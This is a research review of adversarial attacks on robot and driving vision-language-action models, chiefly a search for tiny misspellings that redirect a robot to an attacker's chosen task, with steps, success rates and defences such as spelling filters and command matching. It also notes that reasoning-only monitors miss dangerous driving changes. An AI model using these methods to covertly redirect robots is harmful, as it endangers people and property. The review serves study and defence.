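A vision-language-action model (VLA) reads its instruction again each time it plans, unlike a question-answering model, which reads each question once. On LIBERO, π0.5 plans ten actions, carries out five, then takes a new camera image and plans again, so it reads the instruction 40 times in a 200-step run. OpenVLA plans one action at a time, so it reads the instruction 200 times in a run of that length. A misspelling can affect each of these decisions, and it can also affect later camera images, which depend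 on the robot's earlier actions.

Mistakes can build up in such a loop. Suppose a policy has a probability *p* of making its first mistake at any given decision, and gets every later decision wrong. Over T decisions, the expected number of wrong ones is at most *p*T(T + 1)/2. With *p* = 0.1% and T = 40, this bound is 0.82 wrong decisions, compared with an expected 0.04 if mistakes had no effect on later decisions. Assuming that the policy never recovers is pessimistic, since a robot that misses an object can often see that it missed and reach again.

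Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*, used a similar argument to explain why rewording might harm a robot more than a chatbot. They tested two early systems: VIMA, a small model trained on the same kinds of task as the test, and Instruct2Act, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to write code that controls the robot. One rewording changed "red swirl block" to "vibrant, crimson block adorned with mesmerizing swirling patterns". The table shows their results averaged over four tasks.

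| Instruction | VIMA | Instruct2Act |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 27.8% |
| Synonyms for object names | 64.0% | 11.3% |
| Synonyms for attributes such as colour | 65.0% | 13.4% |
| Paraphrased and reordered | 70.4% | 16.3% |
| Extra description | 64.7% | 10.0% |

The paper's headline drops, 22.2% for VIMA and 14.6% for Instruct2Act, cover changes to the camera images as well as to the instructions. VIMA's losses varied greatly between tasks. Paraphrasing did no harm on one task that required matching words to objects in the scene. On a task that required picking up objects in order and then putting them back, VIMA's success fell from 48.0% to between 8.7% and 16.0%. This is consistent with mistakes building up over the task's many steps, but the task was also VIMA's hardest before any changes.

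Wu and colleagues counted any failure and did not search for wordings that would cause one. In a later study, researchers chose a wrong task in advance and searched for a misspelling that would make the robot do it.

### From "stove" to "staove"

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gokul Puthumanaillam, Vardhan Dongre and colleagues, posted June 2026) describes a robot that is told to "put the bowl on the staove" and puts it on the plate instead. The attacker chooses the instruction's text before the run starts and changes nothing else.

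The text has to meet four conditions:

1. It differs from the original instruction by at most 12 single-character edits.
2. It is readable. This rules out invisible characters, junk words and text that is mostly punctuation.
3. It gives no hint of the attacker's task. A filter rejects the words for that task, their synonyms and close misspellings, and phrases such as "instead" or "ignore". Even "on the stove, not the plate" fails.
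4. It still asks for the original task. A program corrects the spelling and checks that the verb, object, position and destination are unchanged. The original must also be the closest match among the robot's known commands, and a language model must agree that the task is the same.

An attack succeeds only if, at the end of the run, the attacker's task is complete and the original task is not. For example, an attack that makes the robot drop the bowl on the floor fails because neither task is complete.

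These rules remove most of the doubt about whether an edit changes the task itself, as SABER's edits could. For example, a person reading "staove" in a kitchen would not take it to mean a plate. However, no person checked the prompts during the search. The researchers used a separate set of human-labelled examples to tune the language model's judgements.

### Scoring a misspelling on the states it produces

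The attacker uses the robot's own policy to guide the search. For any camera image, the attacker can compare the actions the policy would take given the original instruction, a plain command for the attacker's task ("put the bowl on the plate") and a candidate misspelling. A promising candidate produces actions close to those for the plain command and far from those for the original. The plain command never appears in the final prompt.

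In recordings of a normal run, the arm is always on its way to the stove. A successful misspelling sends the arm elsewhere, and a score based on those recordings doesn't measure what the policy will do there. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore score candidate misspellings partly on images from the runs that earlier candidates produced. They borrow the idea from DAgger, a 2011 method for teaching robots by imitation, which collects training data in the states that the learner itself reaches.

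The search works as follows:

1. Run the robot once with the original instruction and once with the plain command for the attacker's task. Save the images, and record the policy's actions for both texts on each one.
2. Generate up to 512 candidates by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing characters, adding spaces or punctuation, or adding a harmless word. Discard those that break the four conditions.
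3. Score the rest on the saved images and run the robot with the best 16.
4. If none succeeds, add the images from up to four of these runs to the collection and start another round, up to eight in all.
5. After a success, undo the edits one at a time and keep the shortest version that still works.

#### The tracking bound

A mathematical bound explains why the candidate's own states are the right place to measure. Let *D* be the distance between the final state of the misspelled run and the final state of a run with the plain command. Let εₖ be the difference, at planning step *k*, between the actions that the policy chooses with the misspelling and the actions it would choose in the same state with the plain command. Then over K planning steps,

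D ≤ L × Σₖ α^(K−1−k) εₖ

L measures how strongly a difference in action changes the next state, and α measures how much an existing gap between the two runs can grow in one step. In the proof, the gap starts at zero because both runs begin in the same state, and after each step it is at most α times the old gap plus L times the new difference in action.

With 20 planning steps and an α of 1.1, a difference at the first step counts about six times as much as the same difference at the last. With an α of 0.9, it counts about one seventh as much. When *D* is small enough, the bowl ends up on the plate in both runs.

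The bound guarantees success only if several assumptions hold, and nobody has measured L or α for these robots. It also assumes that small changes in action have small effects, which may not be true at the moment a gripper touches a bowl. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on actual runs to decide whether an attack worked. The bound motivates the design of the search but does not predict the success rates.

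#### How much the search contributes

The researchers tested parts of the method on π0.5 in LIBERO's Goal suite. The full search redirected the robot in 95.1% of eligible cases (the main results give 97.9% for the same model and suite), and a search that never added new images to its collection did so in 79.3%. Random edits that met the four conditions redirected it in only 11.7%. An ordinary user's typing error is therefore unlikely to send this robot to one particular wrong task, although it could still make the robot fail.

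The full search reportedly takes 41.6 policy queries per success, which cannot be right if a query is one reading of one prompt with one image, as the paper defines it. At five actions per query, 42 queries cover about 210 steps. That is too few for a search that begins with two complete runs, ends with another, and scores many candidates on many images in between. The figure may count something larger, such as whole runs. The comparison between methods could still hold, since random edits needed about 44 times as many queries per success.

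### Nine policies in simulation

Puthumanaillam and colleagues attacked nine VLAs that produce actions in different ways. The first two columns of results cover all cases. The third covers only cases in which the robot completed both the original task when given the original instruction and the attacker's task when given the plain command.

| Policy | Original task, original instruction | Attacker's task, plain command | Attack success | Characters changed |
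|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 2.6 |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% | 2.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% | 2.4 |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 3.8 |
| MolmoAct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% | 3.1 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 3.7 |
| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 4.2 |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 5.4 |

The average edit is 3.4 characters. The figures in the last column are labeled medians in the paper, but they are more likely means, since a median of whole numbers cannot be 3.7.

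The restriction to eligible cases is sensible, because a typo will not make a robot put the bowl on the plate if it cannot do so when told to. But the success rates therefore do not apply to all cases. For OpenVLA, the first two columns imply that between 46% and 69% of cases were eligible, so the attack redirected the robot in roughly 42% to 64% of all cases. For π0.5, the corresponding range is about 84% to 89%.

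VLA-0 resisted the attack best. It writes its actions as text, and the version tested combined eight outputs for each action, which may have reduced the misspelling's effect. For all nine policies, the attack was least successful on the Long suite, perhaps because a longer task gives the robot more chances to leave the attacker's path.

A bigger limitation is that the search and the final test used the same episode, with the same starting object positions and, for policies that choose their actions partly at random, the same random seed. With up to 128 candidate runs per case, some prompts may have succeeded partly by luck, and repeating the run exactly would not reveal this. The 97.5% for π0.5 is the share of known situations for which the search found a working misspelling. It does not measure how often "staove" would send the bowl to the plate if the bowl started a few centimetres from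 its original position.

### A test on a real arm

The hardware test comes closer to answering that question. Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1 on 20 tabletop tasks with an SO-100, a small arm with five joints and a gripper. They ran the search for misspellings on the arm, and a person reset the objects between runs. Then they tested each final prompt 15 times, moving the objects by up to about 3 cm and turning them by up to about 15 degrees between trials. A person judged the outcomes from the camera recordings without seeing the history of the search.

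Success on the original tasks collapsed with all three models, according to the study's project page, which gives the exact rates only in a chart. This drop is also weaker evidence than redirection, because it includes runs in which the robot failed without being redirected.

The arm's training may have made it easier to attack, because the researchers trained its policies with only one wording of the command for each task.

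### Where the misspelling takes effect

π0.5 splits the misspelled word "staove" into the pieces "st", "a", "o" and "ve". At every layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each piece of the text. To find out how the misspelling changes the robot's behaviour, the researchers gave the model the misspelled instruction and a fixed camera image, replaced one of these vectors with its counterpart from the correctly spelled instruction, and measured how the first few actions changed. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

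Restoring the vectors for the broken-up destination word removed the movement towards the plate, while restoring those for "put" or "bowl" had little effect. This was partly inevitable, since the destination is the only word that differs between the two instructions. Still, the change mostly did not affect the robot through the other words, though it could have spread to them in later layers.

The trace covers only the first actions. To examine the rest of the run, Puthumanaillam and colleagues saved the images from an attacked run and compared the policy's actions for the three texts on each image. For most of the run, the actions for the misspelling were closer to those for the plain command than to those for the original instruction, especially when the original instruction and the plain command called for very different movements.

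It is unclear why these four pieces resemble "plate" to the model. A policy that treats each training sentence as a label would have no label for "staove", and it might respond as if it had received the closest label from training, by some measure that has little to do with spelling. This explanation would fit the trace, but the researchers did not test it.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

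These results are hard to reconcile with tests using blank instructions and changed tasks, which suggest that many of the same policies barely use language. When Fei et al. and Fang et al. gave robots a plain command for a different task in a familiar LIBERO scene, the robots rarely completed it. In the redirection study, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 completed over 90% of such tasks, so the results conflict even for correctly spelled instructions.

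The most likely explanation is a difference in the tasks. "Put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate" both belong to the Goal suite, where the policy was trained on every task in the same scene and must use the instruction to choose between them. A misspelling can therefore switch it from one trained behaviour to another. By contrast, Fei et al. and Fang et al. mostly gave instructions for tasks that the robot had never been trained on in that scene.

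This explanation fits the Goal suite, where the attack succeeded in 83.1% to 97.9% of eligible cases, depending on the policy, but it does not obviously fit the others. In the Object suite, each scene normally goes with one task in training, yet OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.2% of the attacker's tasks there when given the plain command, and misspellings redirected it in 95.0% of eligible cases. Puthumanaillam and colleagues only used attacker's tasks whose objects were in the scene and whose result the simulator could check. They do not say whether the policy had trained on that task in that scene.

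The Goal results are the most trustworthy for now, because it is unclear whether the policies had already practised the attacker's tasks in the other suites. If those tasks were new to the policies, the high scores contradict two other studies, and the contradiction needs explaining. If the policies had practised them, the results are consistent, but the attack is narrower than it sounds, because it can only trigger behaviour that the robot has already learned for that scene. A list of the attacker's tasks for each suite would show which is true.

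### Vague references and negations

The intended word is easy to recover from a misspelling. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead replaced words with different ones, as part of an attack suite called VLA-Fool. With access to the weights of an OpenVLA model trained on LIBERO, they used its gradients to find the most sensitive word in an instruction. They then tried replacements of a particular kind and kept the one that changed the robot's action most.

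One kind of edit makes a reference vague, for example by changing "the black bowl" to "the one". Another adds a negation or changes a comparison, such as "not the largest" for "largest". The paper gives no failure rates for unedited instructions, so the last row of the table takes them from Puthumanaillam and colleagues, who also tested an OpenVLA model trained on LIBERO.

| Share of runs that failed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
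|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague reference | 50.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 75.0% |
| Negation or comparison | 36.7% | 46.7% | 45.2% | 75.0% |
| Original instruction, other study | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% |

The 75% failure rate for negation on the Long suite is weak evidence that VLAs handle negation especially badly in long tasks, though Yan and colleagues interpret it that way. Vague references led to the same failure rate on that suite, and OpenVLA fails nearly half of those tasks even with the original instruction. They also stopped every run after 200 steps, which may be too few for some of the longer tasks. With five trials per task, the rates are approximate.

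Many of these edits also change what the robot should do, so some of the failures are reasonable responses to a different or incomplete request. If an instruction no longer names the bowl, a person might pick up the wrong object too. A robot that correctly obeys "not the largest" will fail a test that still requires the largest. In the Spatial suite, attacks succeeded more often when the edited instruction was less similar in meaning to the original.

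One example does look like a real weakness. The robot could open the middle drawer when told to, but when the instruction identified that drawer by negation, it moved at random and did not go to any drawer. If it had only misunderstood which drawer to open, it would presumably have opened one of the others.

### Driving models that reason in text

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested misspellings on two NVIDIA driving models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Each model takes camera images and a short text prompt, writes a line of reasoning such as "Slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle", and plans a path for the car. The researchers changed capital letters, scrambled words and added character noise to the prompt to imitate errors from speech recognition or faulty text processing. They had no access to the models' weights.

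The researchers ran two tests. The open-loop test used 195 recorded traffic situations, and the car never drove the path the model planned. For each situation, the researchers tried up to 100 random corruptions of the prompt and counted a success if any of them worked. The closed-loop test used 50 simulated drives in which the car did follow the model's path. Here the researchers gave the model one new random corruption at each step, without searching for one that worked. The text therefore kept changing during the drive, unlike the single misspelled sentence in the robot attack.

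| Test and result | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop: meaning of the reasoning changed | 76.5% to 88.9% | 42.2% to 62.6% |
| Open loop: error in the planned path rose by over 1 m | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Closed loop: error in the car's position rose by over 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| Closed loop: error in the car's position rose by over 3 m | 32% | 20% |

The paper's abstract gives the highest open-loop figure for reasoning (89%) and the highest closed-loop figure for the path (72%), but presents both as results from closed-loop simulation. The main text gives 48% to 62% for Alpamayo 1's reasoning in closed loop, while an appendix gives 78% to 90% under what it describes as the standard setting, so the true figure is uncertain.

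Random corruptions had a larger effect in closed loop than the most effective of 100 had in open loop. The thresholds differ, but the gap remains with both set to 1 metre, where the closed-loop figure for Alpamayo 1 is 58%. Small errors that build up during a drive could explain the gap.

Chance could also account for some of the successes in the closed-loop test. The test compares a drive with corrupted text to a drive with clean text, and it counts a success if the corrupted drive is further off course by the threshold distance for about four steps in a row. Teymoorianfard and colleagues note that even clean drives vary because of randomness in the simulator. One clean drive would therefore sometimes be half a metre further off course than another. They do not report a comparison of two clean drives, so we don't know how much of the 72% comes from the corrupted text. The results at 3 metres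 are less open to this objection.

Corrupted text affected safety less than you would expect from the success rates. It led to three or four more collisions for Alpamayo 1 in the 50 drives. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with a clean prompt, and corrupted text sometimes reduced how often it did.

#### Reasoning and driving come apart

In the open-loop test, changes in Alpamayo 1's written reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in its driving. When corruptions changed the reasoning, the planned paths led to slightly fewer collisions than before, but when corruptions changed the path itself, the share of planned paths that led to a collision rose from about 10% to 16%. A safety monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore miss some dangerous changes and flag some harmless ones.

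Correctly spelled prompts with malicious content had little effect on Alpamayo 1. Its average path error was 0.84 to 0.88 metres with these prompts, compared with 0.93 metres for a neutral prompt. After random corruption, malicious and neutral prompts did about equal damage, with success rates of 35.0% and 33.6% against the planned path.

Alpamayo 1 was thus sensitive to a prompt's spelling but largely insensitive to its meaning. The same could be true of robots that seem to ignore language. A policy may do its usual task whatever a well-formed instruction says, yet move differently when the text looks unlike anything in its training. Misspellings could disrupt such a policy, but an attacker could not easily steer it to a chosen task, because no text reliably makes it switch tasks.

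Corruption succeeded more often on longer prompts because they had more text to corrupt. The open-loop success rate against Alpamayo 1's planned path was 15.4% with a 12-token prompt, 33.6% with the standard 29-token prompt and 53.0% with a 51-token prompt. Even the mildest corruption in the study succeeded 24.8% of the time within 100 tries on the standard prompt.

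## Defences and what they cost

The most direct way to stop a misspelling from redirecting a robot is to correct it before the instruction reaches the model. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* tests five text filters of this kind on instructions to π0.5, using LIBERO's Goal suite.

### Cleaning the text before the model reads it

| Filter | Normal success kept | Attack success |
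|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.1% |
| Standardise unusual characters | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Remove extra spaces | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Remove punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| Correct the spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| Substitute the nearest approved command | 94.2% | 7.4% |

Tidying spaces, punctuation or unusual characters doesn't repair a letter typo, so "staove" still reaches the robot. The spelling filter has a vocabulary of task verbs, objects, places and common words. It replaces an unknown word with the closest vocabulary word if there is one clear match within one edit, or within two edits for words of five letters or more. This turns "staove" into "stove". But "st@ove" can get through, because the filter splits it at the symbol and may find no clear match for the pieces. The filter can also spoil a correct instruction. If its vocabulary contains "pen" but not "pan", it changes "put the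 pan on the tray" to "put the pen on the tray".

Command matching compares the whole instruction with a list of approved commands and passes on the closest one, giving equal weight to shared words and edit distance. The robot receives only text from the list, so the user can't ask for anything else. If the list has no command for placing things side by side, a request to set the mug beside the plate can turn into an order to put it on top of the plate. The filter always picks a command, however poor the match, so the robot may do the wrong task when it should have asked what the user meant. Requiring a minimum match score would fix that, but more requests would be rejected.

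The 94.2% figure understates this drawback because it was measured on benchmark tasks rather than the full range of requests a user might make. For a robot with a short list of tasks, a menu would offer the same protection.

A language model can correct instructions without a fixed vocabulary. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, using two small models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, on three text-classification tasks. They altered the instruction but not the text being classified. Some edits introduced typos, such as "clahsify", and others replaced words, turning "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Estimating the emotion". The table shows how much of its accuracy the model lost.

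| Defence | Loss from typos | Loss from replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Self-denoising, once | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Self-denoising, repeated, by a fine-tuned model | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Representation alignment | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Majority vote over several rewrites | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0% | 18.2% |

In self-denoising, the model is given a few examples and tries to restore the original instruction, then uses the result. This removed most of the damage from typos but only about a quarter of the damage from replaced words, plausibly because a replacement such as "emotion" is a valid word and therefore harder to spot. The fine-tuned model did much better on replaced words. However, some of its 2,900 training pairs came from PromptBench, the collection that also supplied the test instructions, so it may have been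 trained on edits very similar to those in the test.

Representation alignment trains a small set of added weights so that an altered instruction produces nearly the same internal vectors as the original. Perplexity smoothing replaces influential words with more predictable ones, and it made the losses worse. This fits the earlier results for IFEval++ prompts and renamed planning problems, where perplexity poorly predicted which text would cause a failure.

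None of these methods noticeably changed accuracy on clean instructions. They differ more in how much computation they need. An application that uses one instruction for thousands of texts has to denoise that instruction only once, while the majority vote processes every text several times.

### Training on altered inputs

Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful robot runs in altered LIBERO scenes. The training data covered six of the seven kinds of change in their benchmark and left out the robot's starting pose, so the starting-pose row of the table shows how the model handles a kind of change absent from that data.

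| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Reworded instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Starting pose (not in training) | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| All tasks | 67.9% | 79.5% |

About half of the overall gain comes from the camera tasks. With a new starting pose, the retrained robot still succeeds only 30% of the time, while UniVLA, which had none of this training, succeeds 46.2% of the time. The gain of 8.6 points may come from the extra training itself rather than from the altered scenes, because Fei and colleagues didn't test the same amount of extra training on ordinary scenes.

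The method used to make the training data explains much of this pattern. The researchers replayed recorded movements in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded. Replaying works when only the appearance changes, because the same movement is still correct. A new starting pose requires a different movement, which the recordings don't contain. For the same reason, the training scenes include extra objects but no repositioned targets. Covering new starting poses and target positions would require new demonstrations, which take far more effort than replays.

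The gain on reworded instructions also needs careful interpretation, because the new wordings came with familiar scenes, where a robot can succeed in most suites without using the instruction at all. This training does little to teach a robot that ignores the instruction to start using it.

Combinations of changes may remain a problem too. Before the retraining, Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes and found that it succeeded less often than expected from the effect of each change alone. The retraining took 100,000 steps on eight A100 GPUs. Their comparison covers only altered tasks, so it doesn't show whether normal performance suffered.

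Language models also depend on training with examples similar to the test. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on new variants of the IFEval prompts, using answers from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the checks. The model's reliable@10, the share of cases in which all ten versions of a prompt pass, rose from 34.8% to over 45% within about 200 steps. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, lowered it slightly. They removed only exact duplicates of the test prompts from the training data, so the gain may not extend to requirements that IFEval doesn't contain.

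#### Training against an attack

Developers can also train a model on changes chosen by an attacker. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) did this for images in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their attack, EDPA, places a patch over about 5% of the camera image. As a defence, they retrained OpenVLA's visual encoder to give patched images the same embeddings as clean ones, and kept updating the patch as the encoder improved. The table shows the robot's failure rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

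| Patch | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA (used in training) | 100.0% | 65.8% |
| UPA (not used in training) | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| UADA (not used in training) | 97.4% | 78.3% |

Retraining almost eliminated the effect of random patches, but lowered normal success by about 1.5 points. It also helped against two attacks that the encoder hadn't trained on. The robot still failed most tasks under every optimised patch, including at least 86% of tasks on the Long suite. Testing only random patches would therefore give the false impression that retraining had solved the problem.

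### Checking answers and trying again

When a program can check answers, a system can generate several and return one that passes, a method called rejection sampling. Dong and colleagues tried it on IFEval++, counting a case as a success if each of its ten prompts had at least one passing answer. With three answers per prompt, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B both beat the 71.0% that Llama 3.3 70B had reached with one. Scores levelled off at about twelve answers.

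If every answer had the same independent chance *p* of passing, the chance of success on all ten prompts would be

[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]¹⁰

With *p* = 0.9, this is 35% for one answer and 99% for three. Real failures cluster on particular prompts, so retries soon fix the failures caused by chance and leave the prompts that the model almost never gets right.

Generating twelve answers takes about twelve times as much compute as generating one. The experiment was also a best case, because Dong and colleagues assumed a reliable checker was available. In ordinary use, a system would first have to work out the requirements from the user's prompt, and it could misread them. No short program can check the answer to a request like "make this letter more persuasive".

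Longer reasoning is another way to spend computation on an answer. It clearly helped GPT-5-mini, but it sometimes made Qwen3 32B less reliable.

#### Feedback for planners

Plans are easier to check. Obadinma and Zhu tested their optimised names on planners with three kinds of help. With verifier feedback, the model gets up to three attempts and receives an explanation of what was wrong with each failed plan. In step-by-step planning, it receives the result of each action before choosing the next. With LLMFP, it writes the task as an optimisation problem, which a formal solver solves. Each cell shows the success rate with the original names and then with the optimised ones.

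| Task and planner | Plan in one go | Verifier feedback | Step by step | LLMFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 → 0.14 | 0.85 → 0.27 | 0.99 → 0.53 | 0.98 → 0.03 |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 0.93 → 0.16 | 1.00 → 0.32 | 0.99 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.18 |
| Go To Object, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.97 → 0.29 | 1.00 → 0.74 | 1.00 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.20 |
| Go To Object, o4-mini | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.87 | 0.95 → 0.67 |
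| Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.89 → 0.33 | 0.92 → 0.76 | 0.64 → 0.16 | 0.72 → 0.30 |
| Blocks World, o4-mini | 0.92 → 0.40 | 0.96 → 0.44 | 0.84 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.12 |

Verifier feedback raised success under attack in all six rows. Some of that improvement must come from having three attempts. For R1 in Blocks World, three independent attempts with a 0.33 chance each would succeed at least once 70% of the time, close to the observed 76%. Plain retries would probably succeed less often than 70%, since the model fails repeatedly on some sets of names, but Obadinma and Zhu didn't test plain retries.

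Step-by-step planning was the best protection in Unlock and Go To Object. In Blocks World it was the worst or nearly the worst, and it hurt both planners even with ordinary names. It requires an environment where a wrong action does no lasting harm.

A verifier can also reject every invalid plan, so the system returns no plan instead of a bad one. Success rates don't show this benefit. But a verifier needs a correct formal description of the task, and anyone who has one can usually give it directly to a classical planner, which ignores the names used in it.

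#### A correct solver with the wrong problem

LLMFP with R1 fell from 0.98 to 0.03 on Unlock after renaming, the largest drop of any method in the table, even though its solver treats names as arbitrary symbols. The renamed problems were all still solvable.

The weak point is the translation. The solver receives only the language model's version of the task, so if that version contains a wrong rule, the solver will correctly solve a different problem.

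In the three-block example from the start, red sits on blue and the goal is to have orange on blue. If the model omits the rule that picking up a block requires an empty hand, the solver can return a three-step plan: unstack red from blue, pick up orange, stack orange on blue. The plan is valid and optimal under the rules the solver received, but in the real task the second step fails because the hand is still holding red.

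Confusing names make such mistakes more likely, since the model has to copy every name into the right place in every rule. In LLMFP, the model assesses its own work after a failure, but a model that has misread the rules may misjudge the result in the same way. The translation step can reduce the number of problems solved even without an attack. With the original names in Blocks World, o4-mini solved 92% of the problems by planning in one go and 20% through LLMFP.

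### Attackers who know about the defence

Let N be a filter, and let F(x′) measure how badly the model fails on the text x′. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter looks for the x′ that maximises F(x′), while one who does looks for the x′ that maximises F(N(x′)), the damage with the filter in place. Replaying old attacks only shows that the filter stops text chosen to break the unfiltered model. For example, a filter that strips punctuation would stop an attack that used only punctuation, but the attacker could then switch to letters.

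Of these defences, only the robot's text filters were reported with this kind of test. Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe rerunning the whole search through each filter, including the step that undoes unnecessary edits.

They report that the punctuation filter changed 73.6% of the attack prompts that the search returned, which is hard to reconcile with this description. Added punctuation can't help the attacker if the filter deletes it, so the search should have undone most of those edits. A few could survive because they replace a letter, as in "st.ve", but 73.6% seems too many to explain this way. The figure would make more sense if the prompts came from a search run without the filter. In that case, an attacker who knows about the filter could probably achieve higher success rates than those in the table.

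The results also depend on a rule that a real attacker doesn't have to follow. The attack may use only prompts from which a spelling program can recover the original command. A defender who ran the same program on each prompt before it reached the robot should stop nearly every permitted attack, so the 31.8% that beat the spelling filter exploit differences between that program and the filter.

Command matching gives an informed attacker a new target. If a misspelled instruction most closely matches a different approved command, the filter replaces it with a clean version of the wrong command, which the robot then carries out as reliably as any other.

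The other studies provide less evidence about informed attackers. Agrawal and colleagues don't describe a search through the denoising step, and Xu and colleagues don't describe making new patches for the retrained encoder. Obadinma and Zhu tried the same names on every planning method, without optimising new ones against each. Names optimised against a planner with a verifier might do more damage. Both Fei and colleagues and Dong and colleagues used fixed sets of changes with no attacker, so their gains apply to ordinary variation.

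### What a guarantee could cover

Withstanding even a well-informed attacker shows only that a particular search failed. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change can alter the result. Puthumanaillam and colleagues leave certified defences for robot commands to future work, but a limited certificate follows from how their spelling filter works.

If an attacker makes at most *e* letter edits to a word, and every other word in the vocabulary is at least 2*e* + 1 edits from the original, the damaged word is at most *e* edits from the original and at least *e* + 1 from any other word. The filter then restores the original, as long as *e* is within its correction limit. In a vocabulary of "put", "the", "bowl", "on", "stove" and "plate", the closest word to "stove" is "the", three edits away. The filter therefore repairs any single-letter edit to "stove", and the robot receives the same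 text as it would without the attack.

This doesn't cover a paraphrase or a space that splits the word in two. It also fails when the vocabulary contains both "pan" and "pen", which are one edit apart.

Randomised smoothing, which inspired the perplexity method that Agrawal and colleagues tested, can give guarantees without a dictionary. For example, a classifier could label many random copies of a 100-word film review, each keeping only ten of the words, and take a majority vote. One changed word appears in about 10% of the copies, so it can change at most about 10% of the votes. If "positive" had clearly more than 60% of the votes before the change, it still wins. The method requires many model runs, each on a badly damaged text.

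This method works poorly on short commands. If each copy of a six-word command keeps three words, one changed word affects half of the votes. A guarantee against every one-word change would also be wrong for a robot, because changing "stove" to "plate" should change what it does. The certificate should cover only changes that preserve the meaning, which are much easier to define for typos and consistent renamings than for paraphrases.

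## What failure under attack shows about generalisation

A model that has learned the rule behind a task, and not just surface cues that usually accompany the right answer, should be unaffected by changes that don't alter the rule's output. Let *g* be the rule, *f* the model, and x′ a meaning-preserving variant of an input x. Then g(x′) = g(x), and if *f* agrees with *g* on every input, f(x′) = f(x), both up to renaming. A single wrong answer to a valid variant therefore proves that the model and the rule differ somewhere. It doesn't show how often they differ, or how the model reached its correct answers. Stability also proves little by itself, since a robot whose actions don't depend on its instruction would pass every rewording test.

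### Tests with held-out combinations

Before language models could plan, researchers tested whether a model had learned rules by leaving some combinations of words out of its training data. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump left" and "walk twice", each with one correct sequence of actions. The rules are simple. "Twice", for example, means doing the action two times, whatever it is. Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks on part of the set and tested them on the rest.

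| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 99.8% |
| Commands needing longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only by itself | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was easier because the networks had seen the left-turn action in many other commands, such as "walk left". Even so, one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", which is hard to explain if it had learned what "and" means.

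Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks couldn't extract systematic rules, but conceded that a network that has only seen "jump" alone has little evidence that jumping works like walking. When they added eight combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on other "jump" combinations rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but gradually and with many examples. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues questioned whether SCAN always measures the intended kind of generalisation. Models that did well on it didn't necessarily do well on the reverse task of turning actions back into commands.

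*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) moved the commands into a grid world. In its test, gSCAN, which circle counts as the "small circle" depends on the other circles present. A standard network scored 97.7% on random test commands but failed most of the tests with held-out combinations. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tried a general-purpose transformer that linked the words and the grid more closely. It scored at least 99% on five of the eight tests, including one on relative size where the earlier network had scored 35%. Much of the original failure was therefore due to the network's design rather than to learning from examples.

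The transformer still scored 0%, 0% and 22% on the other three tests. One required walking to the south-west, a direction missing from training. The other two required new uses of "cautiously" and "while spinning". In those two, the agent usually stopped in the right place but didn't move in the required manner.

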